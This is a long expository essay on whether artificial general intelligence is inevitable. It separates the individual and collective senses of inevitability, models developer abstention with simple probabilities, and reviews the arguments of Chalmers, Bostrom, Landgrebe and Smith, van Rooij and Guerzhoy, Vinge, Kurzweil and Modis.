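# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable? The published arguments, and what a newcomer should read

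## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or surpasses human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build one. Many people, including some who work at those companies and some who fear what the companies are doing, believe AGI will arrive no matter what anyone chooses. Others disagree. The dispute involves computer science, economics and the history of technology, and is partly about what "inevitable" means.

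In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a newcomer named Amy asked what makes AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) inevitable, and whether people can't simply decide not to build them. She posted the question on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. She was already convinced that both were coming, but had not found a reason to think they had to come. She asked which studies or articles make that argument, and which "sequences", the long series of linked essays that many members treat as the forum's curriculum. The replies offered a range of opinions and one link, to a writer on the evolution of war.

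### AGI and superintelligence

The loose definition of AGI given above is close to the one in Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range predictions about AI. They say they have nothing overly precise in mind. Other writers are more exact but disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. At the lower end is "high-level machine intelligence", which can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A more demanding concept requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated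 adult, and propose measuring AI systems with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people.

The choice of definition matters because a system could match a typical worker years before it could match the best expert. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether AGI is near. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most current definitions, on the grounds that human cognition is not itself general and that a definition has to be measurable. If that is right, anyone who calls AGI inevitable has a problem, because nobody could ever show that the prediction had failed. The loose definition is still enough for most of the argument, since profit and rivalry, for example, would push companies towards AGI under any of these definitions. But a forecast with a date needs a specific threshold.

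Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Public discussion often blurs it with AGI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes people using either word for an artificial mind that surpasses human cognition across all domains. But a person could consistently believe that nobody can stop AGI and that people can still stop superintelligence, because superintelligence would take further work and perhaps a further decision. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, hold a similar position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits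 on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), which suggests that they don't consider superintelligence inevitable.

### Five claims under one word

A person who calls AGI inevitable may mean any of the following:

- AGI is possible.
- Someone will build AGI some day.
- Someone will build AGI soon.
- Someone will build AGI whatever any single person, company or state decides. This is inevitability in the individual sense.
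- Someone will build AGI whatever humanity decides together, by law, treaty or shared restraint. This is inevitability in the collective sense.

Only inevitability in the collective sense would mean the answer to Amy's question is no. Dates aside, it is also by far the strongest claim. If AGI will come whatever humanity decides together, then it will come whatever one company decides, it will come some day, and it is possible, but none of those three claims implies the first.

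Inevitability is easiest to distinguish from possibility. Nothing in physics forbids a city of ten million people in Antarctica, but nobody expects one. The essay *human level ai is not inevitable* quotes Altman telling the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", a deliberate paraphrase of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Taken literally, the remark implies that every possible technology will eventually exist. It becomes plausible only with an added premise about people, such as that they are curious, greedy, or afraid of each other. Such premises may well be true, but they need their own support.

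"Some day" is also vague because it sets no time limit. Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over so long a period. A speaker can then defend the claim by talking about the next million years and use it to justify what a company does this year. Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that "AGI is 5-inevitable" means that AGI is bound to arrive within five years. This makes the speaker name a date, but the speaker still doesn't have to say whose decisions could change the outcome.

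Ancient philosophers discussed a mistake, called the Idle Argument, that people can also make about AGI. A sick man reasons that calling a doctor is pointless, because he doesn't need one if he is going to recover, and a doctor can't help if he isn't. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) gives the first premise in general form: if an event E will occur, then E will occur whether or not you do Φ, where Φ is some related action. The premise is false whenever the action is among the causes of the event. The Stoic Chrysippus replied along these lines that the man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result. Likewise, a forecast that someone will build AGI by 2035 may be true because governments and companies will decide to let it happen. We could not infer from the forecast what would happen if they decided differently.

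Even if AGI is coming soon, it doesn't follow that it is inevitable. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". In the same statement, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe. A day later he added, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that "this path is not inevitable". It is not entirely clear whether "this path" meant superintelligence itself or the loss of human control over it, but his position is consistent either way, since a thing can be close and still be stoppable. Some of his readers took the closeness as a reason to stop it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*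 quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, who responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Ten developers and one rule

The remaining sense is individual inevitability, the one on the list that people most easily confuse with collective inevitability. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose that ten developers could each build AGI, and that each independently has a 90% chance of abstaining. The probability that all ten abstain is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so AGI arrives with a probability of about 65%, even though each developer will very probably abstain. If one developer becomes certain to abstain, the probability of no AGI rises only to 0.9^9, or about 39%. If one developer instead becomes certain to build it, that probability falls to zero.

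Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good and can each undertake an initiative that affects all the others. They show that if each agent acts on her own judgment, the group will go ahead more often than is optimal, even if none of them is reckless. It takes only one agent who judges the initiative too favourably, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

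The 35% figure depends heavily on how many developers there are and on their deciding independently. Borretti counts "de facto two frontier AI companies", and two developers would both abstain with probability 0.81. His count looks low, since Meta is also working on superintelligence. But if the ten developers face the same choice afresh every year, the chance that none of them has built AGI after five years is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Real companies also watch each other. If all ten did whatever the first one did, they would all abstain with probability 0.9, even though each was no less inclined to build. If instead the others hurried at the first sign that one was building, the prospects of avoiding AGI would be far worse than the figures for independent decisions suggest.

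Now put a single enforced rule over all ten. While the rule holds, nobody builds AGI. If it fails, the developers go back to deciding one by one. Writing r for the probability that the rule holds, the chance that nobody builds is

r + (1 − r) × 0.35.

The chance that nobody builds AGI is then about 67% if r is 0.5, and about 93% if r is 0.9. But the collapse of a rule might set off a race, with each developer having only a 0.5 probability of abstaining. All ten would then abstain about once in a thousand cases, so the chance that nobody builds AGI would be almost equal to r, the probability that the rule holds.

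With a hundred developers instead of ten, the chance that all of them independently abstain is about three in a hundred thousand. AGI is then practically inevitable in the individual sense, and any one developer's refusal makes almost no difference. But a rule that all hundred obeyed would still stop AGI. So inevitability in the individual sense does not entail inevitability in the collective sense, however many developers there are.

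None of this gives us a value for r. One person who replied to Amy argued that r can be high only if everyone able to build AGI either chooses not to or is prevented, and that prevention takes rules backed by enough monitoring and force. They did not expect such rules in time. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI asked for shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It had some experience of abstaining, having paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin notes, OpenAI does not say in the post who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that did not. Without knowing both, it is hard to give r a particular value.

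At a conference panel in November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). This may be a good objection to enforcing a ban, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail. If anything, it assumes that a state willing to carry out that much surveillance could make the ban work. The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many places have to be watched. Borretti thinks there are few, because pushing the frontier forward even slightly costs hundreds of billions of dollars and only a small set of people know how to do it. If the cost fell far enough for a small firm to manage it, Hodak's objection would be stronger.

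### The argument in full

In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published the first claim that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, was inevitable. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge held that people could be more certain of the outcome than of the technical process leading to it, which he thought was unpredictable and unimportant. Ten years later he offered three mechanisms, which were the constant acceleration of technology, an eventual explosion of machine intelligence, and the human desire for competitive advantage. He argued that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to have them first. This third mechanism made the case for inevitability depend partly on a theory of how people behave, as most later versions also do.

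Put together from the various forms in which people advance it, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is possible.
2. Technical progress is leading towards AGI and will reach it if it continues.
3. People discover technologies rather than choose them, so that once the groundwork exists somebody will take the next step.
4. AGI would be so profitable that companies and investors will not leave it unbuilt.
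5. No company or state can afford to stop on its own, because a rival will build AGI anyway.
6. No law, treaty or shared restraint will hold over everyone who could build AGI, for as long as it would have to.

Therefore, someone will build AGI whatever humanity decides together.

The premise of possibility supports only the claim that AGI is possible, though every other premise depends on it. The premise of continued progress could support the claim that AGI will arrive some day, or even soon if somebody can measure the rate of progress and show that it will last. Either conclusion, however, is conditional on progress continuing. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in an AI-driven transformation of society, such as Vinge, who hold that it must happen, from "weak" ones, who hold that it probably will. Their example of a weak believer is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009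 named two conditions for such a transformation: that present technological trends continue, and that superintelligence proves feasible. He thought both were likely to hold but that neither could be guaranteed in advance. Someone who argues this way is making a forecast, possibly a very confident one. A forecast of 95% already includes a guess about what people will decide, so it cannot show that their decisions make no difference.

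The premise of discovery, which the start-up Mechanize has defended in an essay, could support inevitability in the individual sense. If discoverers are replaceable, one who holds back changes only who invents the technology and perhaps when. Inevitability in the collective sense also requires something close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its strong form holds that this logic dictates how society changes.

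*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the strong form does not fit much of human history and understates how far institutions and interests help steer technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticizes the rhetoric of a 2024 essay in which Altman starts the history of computing when people "figured out how to melt sand". The paper argues that starting with the raw material makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like a natural process. That is a fair account of how the passage persuades, but it does not show that determinism is false, which would require historical evidence.

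Profit and rivalry also strongly support the individual sense. If AGI would make its owner immensely rich, someone else will probably pursue it when one company declines, and a state that fears its rivals has a further reason to continue. But much of the law exists to stop people from acting on motives such as profit. Rivals who fear and distrust each other have a reason to race, but for the same reason they both have something to gain from an agreement that each could check. Without the sixth premise, then, the argument supports only the individual sense.

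People would have to build AGI, so if everyone able to build it abstained, there would be none. Calling AGI inevitable in the collective sense can therefore only mean that humanity's attempts at restraint would fail, however serious they were, through cheating, weak enforcement or the collapse of agreements. This is a claim about institutions, and it is much stronger than the prediction that governments will not try very hard. The replies to Amy show how easily people confuse the two claims. One reply granted that people could in theory decide collectively not to build AGI, but called it "intractably hard" to get everyone to agree and to keep the agreement in private. Another writer in the thread expected developers to succeed quickly but was confident that countries could coordinate politically to prevent a catastrophe.

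Rejecting the sixth premise does not mean that everybody has a say in the decision. *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, states that there is "nothing inevitable about AGI's arrival" and that it is a choice, but one that only a few people are making at present.

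## Whether AGI can be built at all

Most people who call AGI inevitable assume that it is possible. Fisher and Severini list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the non-technical questions that divide those who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it. "Possible" can mean that no law of nature rules AGI out, or that people could build it. Several of the critics below accept that AGI is possible in the first sense but deny that it is in the second.

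### Brains and evolution

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers offered two arguments that human-level AI is coming. By "AI" he means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is near the lower end of definitions of AGI. His emulation argument is as follows.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
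3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Calling the brain a machine means that its parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ appear to. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

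The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by claiming that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that we could emulate any machine this way. He also points out that our understanding of biological machines keeps improving, and he sees no limit to this progress. But the claim about microphysics concerns what a simulation could do if we had all the relevant facts about a brain. It doesn't show that anyone will obtain them.

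Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so we can too, before long. Evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Neither argument depends on a particular method. Chalmers doubts that anyone will write an AI program from scratch, but he leaves open brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning.

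Evolution is good evidence that intelligence can arise without an intelligent designer, but weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion. Its inhabitants would still find, as we do, that evolution had produced intelligence, just as they would if it evolved on every second planet. Our existence is therefore little evidence of how much luck evolution needed, although details of the evolutionary record, such as how often similar abilities evolved independently, may be better evidence. Chalmers mentions luck, and a history too complex for us to duplicate, as ways to resist the argument from evolution, and he claims only a prima facie case for it.

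### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Both of these arguments conclude that there will be AI "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, such as a nuclear war that could set technology back enormously; disinclination, if people don't want to build AI when the time comes; and active prevention, if governments stop the research by legal, financial or military means.

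Deliberate prevention belongs on this list because it can stop people from building AI without removing their ability to build it. Chalmers assumes that someone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. So "we will be able to build AI" implies "there will be AI" only if people want to build it and nobody stops them. If governments successfully banned AI, the brain would still be a machine and people might still be able to emulate it.

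Chalmers does not count everything that could stop AI from arriving as a "defeater", because that would make his conclusion trivial. For example, if nobody could ever emulate a brain, that would refute a premise of the emulation argument rather than count as a defeater.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning either disinclination or active prevention. But he finds it far from obvious that there will be any, and he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also considers a possible reply from those who think superintelligence is inevitable, that a single AI more intelligent than any human might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance if it greatly valued creating still more intelligent successors. He allows that this may be correct if such a system came first, but if other systems of similar ability came earlier, they might control it. The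 reply applies only once somebody has built a system beyond the human level, and it gives no reason to think that this is inevitable.

### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), covers technology in general. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

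The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version of the hypothesis, in which people will eventually obtain every technological capability that physics allows, provided that development efforts do not cease. Bostrom limits his claim to important basic capabilities. He also writes "effectively cease", so his condition could fail even if some research continued.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the box eventually fills if you keep pouring. Likewise, funding decisions may affect which capabilities come early, but not which ones come in the end. If AGI is possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that we will eventually have it unless research effectively stops.

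That condition leaves inevitability in the collective sense unproved, because people decide whether research continues, and the conjecture only covers what happens if it does. Still, few people would give up medicine and engineering to avoid AGI. Most advocates of restraint want to know whether humanity could stop work on AGI alone and continue other research.

If the conjecture is true, humanity could not do so forever. But Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to achieve however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they were able to develop, even though other research continued. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that a ban must fail is assuming their conclusion.

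Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is that general advances in instruments and understanding may eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. This is plausible for neglected technologies, but if a technology is prohibited, somebody may be watching for such an effort, and whether they would catch it depends on how the ban is enforced. His reasoning still suggests that a ban on AGI would get harder to enforce as the rest of science advanced.

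### Behaviour without understanding

The philosopher John Searle holds that computation is not enough for understanding. Chalmers describes this view, and a similar one held by Ned Block, as the claim that even if we could emulate the human brain, the emulation would not necessarily have a mind or be intelligent. It might do everything a person does and still lack consciousness, understanding and thoughts that are about anything.

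Chalmers disagrees, and believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have these things too. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because he stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The usual definitions of AGI also concern what a system can do. A machine that did almost every job as well as a person would put people out of work even if it understood nothing, so Searle could be entirely right about minds and AGI would be no less likely.

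Other philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer could even match what people do. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses unusual quantum processes, perhaps we could build devices that use them too. This reply keeps AGI possible, but it doesn't show that companies can build it on the ordinary computers they are using now.

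### The argument from complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists, so they accept that the mind is entirely physical. They argue that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the system does. They think nobody can construct such a model of human intelligence, because it comes from an organism that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, changes as it goes, and never settles into a fixed range of possible states. Mathematics can describe such "complex systems" only partially and for limited purposes.

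The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses has 0.9 times as much after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of her stake left.

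Machine learning works by reducing a system's errors on past data. Statistical theory guarantees that errors will stay low on new cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution as the past data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from outside any distribution that anyone has sampled, so the guarantee never applies. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but in their view this does not help. The theorem does not show that training on finite data will find such a network.

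An obvious objection, which also underlies the emulation argument, is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical systems. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require measuring the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their environment, which nobody could do. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory and would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

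Measurement is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to emulate a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour, which may need far less detail. The argument about a single trajectory is less persuasive. A person is also a single trajectory, and an AGI would have to cope with the world about as well as a person does, which doesn't require a model that predicts the world.

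The step from "nobody can model human intelligence" to "nobody can build AGI" is even harder to justify. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also think the brain is physical, so they have to accept that a physical system can have this ability. Evolution produced that system without a mathematical model of anything. They can reply that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run mathematical models. But a program that deals well with new situations need not be a model of the human brain, or of everything it might encounter. To rule out AGI, they would have to show that no such program can exist or that nobody could ever find one. They can't show either by pointing out that success isn't guaranteed, because a system can succeed without a guarantee.

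Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail on tests whose material is continually renewed and absent from their training. Much of their paper is about defects in popular benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI audited 138 problems from one widely used coding test and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that defective tests don't prove AGI is impossible. They also concede that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to exclude leaked material, which isn't what their prediction would lead us to expect.

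### A proof about learning from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour exists. It claims to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

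They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something that a human might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that chose at random would succeed 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt, as long as her chance of doing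 so also shrinks no faster than that.

The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to tell which. (Like other results of this kind, his depends on the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems has no efficient solution.)

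Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour. We could run the method many times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, we would know that a perfect program existed, and if it did not, we would know that none existed. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

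In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on the labelled strings without contradiction. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learning method can use that structure. For example, people's moves in chess follow the rules of chess. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every distribution of the kind it allows, which computer scientists already knew.

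Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if sound, would also apply to tasks that machines can learn. Its mathematics would stay the same if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train image recognition. Learning to classify those photographs would then be intractable, yet machines have learned to do it. The same reasoning would apply to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is easy to learn.

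Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also require accounting for the built-in biases of real learning methods, which suit some kinds of data, as the design of certain neural networks suits natural images. One might look for a part of human behaviour that no method could learn, such as the very complicated algorithms people can carry out with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, and notes that the data might include their intermediate steps, which would make learning easier.

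Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable. It doesn't show that such learning is tractable, and he doesn't say that it does. Even a sound proof wouldn't rule out other ways of building AGI. Someone who emulated a brain, for example, would use information about its structure as well as samples of human behaviour. An AGI might also do human work to a human standard while behaving in ways that no human would.

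Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must prove that an efficient procedure for finding it exists and that they have that procedure. This is a fair demand on someone who claims that failure is impossible, but it asks too much of a forecaster, who can rely on evidence short of proof. Guerzhoy agrees that no proof of inevitability exists.

### If AGI is possible

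None of these objections shows that AGI is impossible, and the existence of brains is a good reason to think it is possible. If we also accept the arguments from emulation and evolution, AGI will arrive within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a decision by humanity to stop it.

The possibility of AGI would be a strange reason to think people cannot decide against building it, since they only have a decision to make if it is possible. Even if AGI is possible, present methods may not lead to it, and we don't know how long they would take. Answering those questions requires evidence about the actual course of AI research, which arguments about brains and evolution cannot provide.

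## Arguments from trends and expert forecasts

People can predict AGI without knowing how anyone will build it. One method is to plot some measure of technical progress, extend the line, and read off a date. Another is to ask people who work on AI for their forecasts. Writers who call AGI inevitable have used both methods.

According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams started in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, which he later applied to thought as well. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

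### Vinge's date and his certainty

Vinge made his claim in a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the extract printed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He added that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead would need "a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. So even the earliest version of the claim allowed for what Chalmers later called a defeater.

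In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a very steady rate for decades. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected single neurons do far more computing than is generally believed, which could leave the hardware of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and no machine would ever "wake up". He returned to the possibility in a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?",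 which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates to 2007.

Vinge used the hardware trend to estimate when the singularity would happen, but he based his certainty that it would happen on competition. He claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world is in deadly fear of it, because a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This argument doesn't depend on the hardware trend, and if it is wrong, the trend can't show that the singularity is inevitable.

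### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to derive the certainty from the trend itself. Fisher and Severini call his work the most ambitious defence of "strong transformationalism", their term for the view, which he shared with Vinge, that AI must transform society. They find similar reasoning in Altman, who in 2021 called an exponential future "unstoppable", and in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

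Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology, like biological evolution, builds on its own results, so progress speeds up as people use today's tools to make better ones. He accepts that each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. Overall growth continues, he argues, because engineers then move to a new method with a higher limit. He counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

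A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose, for illustration, each method makes computers 100 times more powerful over twenty years and then stalls, and a new method is always ready to take over. Computers are 100 times more powerful after twenty years, 10,000 times after forty, and a million times after sixty. Each method's progress levels off, but power grows by the same factor in every twenty-year period, so growth is exponential over the long run.

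For this to work, each new method has to multiply power by as much as the last one did, in the same amount of time. If every method took twice as long as the one before it, power would keep growing, but no longer exponentially. The millionfold improvement would take 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 years, and the next hundredfold improvement would take another 160.

As evidence that new methods have arrived on time, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

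He explains this with a simple model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computation. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of computation. This gives

dW/dt = cNW,

where c is a constant. If spending stays the same, W grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially at a rate g from a starting level N₀, then

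W(t) = W(0) × exp[(cN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

which is a "double exponential", an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The formula that Kurzweil prints at this point actually simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but the curve he fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

Five methods give only four transitions, which is not many for a law. For the next transition, Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional computing to take over, with carbon nanotubes as one candidate. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, reports that manufacturers now stack transistors on top of one another and that the number in a package has continued to grow exponentially. But it also reports that nanotube computing has not succeeded and that the cost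 per transistor has risen in recent generations of chips.

Kurzweil extends his law beyond computing to the origin of life and all of human history by plotting major milestones and showing that the gaps between them shrink. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that people know more about the recent past than the distant past, so a list of memorable events will be crowded towards the present even if important events have always been equally common. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease, the railway and other milestones that would not have fitted the pattern.

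When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit his curves, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more points made the trends clearer. He asked whether anyone really thought a calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This is a good answer about the price of computing, which anybody can check, but it doesn't help with milestones, because there is no agreed way to measure an event's importance. Kurzweil also found the same pattern in fifteen lists of milestones drawn up by other people, but those lists could all have had the same bias towards recent events.

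Kurzweil's hardware forecasts could all be correct without AGI following. He predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023, but he says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that AGI also requires the software of intelligence. He expected that software to come mainly from detailed scans of the brain. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best non-invasive scans of living human brains in 2024 were not appreciably sharper than those of 2000.

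### The early part of an S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist whose research supplied much of the milestone data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. His most basic objection, in *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), is that every exponential that describes real growth is part of some logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve.

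A logistic curve has the equation

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and m is the time at which x reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the curve is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = L × e^(k(t − m)). If f is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, so that f = x/L, then a little algebra gives

x(t) = E(t) × (1 − f).

At 5% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 5% below the exponential, so a 5% measurement error would be enough to hide the difference. At half the ceiling, the logistic curve has fallen to half the exponential and the bend is obvious, but by then most of the rapid growth is over.

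Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which growth begins to look explosive. Modis calculates that on a logistic curve the knee comes at no more than about 13% of the ceiling. A quantity at 13% of its ceiling can still grow by a factor of about 7.7. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis puts the growth remaining after the knee at about one order of magnitude, which rules out runaway growth.

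But a factor of ten might be enough for AGI. Suppose that AGI requires ten times today's level on some measure of progress. If we are now at 5% of the ceiling, progress will reach AGI at half the ceiling. That would take about 4.2 of the early doubling times, compared with 3.3 for a pure exponential, so the S-curve causes only a short delay. If we are at 13% of the ceiling, progress will stop short of AGI. Past data might fit both possibilities almost equally well. Modis's objection is a strong one against Kurzweil's singularity, because we can't infer endless exponential growth from an exponential past. But it doesn't establish whether AGI lies above or below the ceiling.

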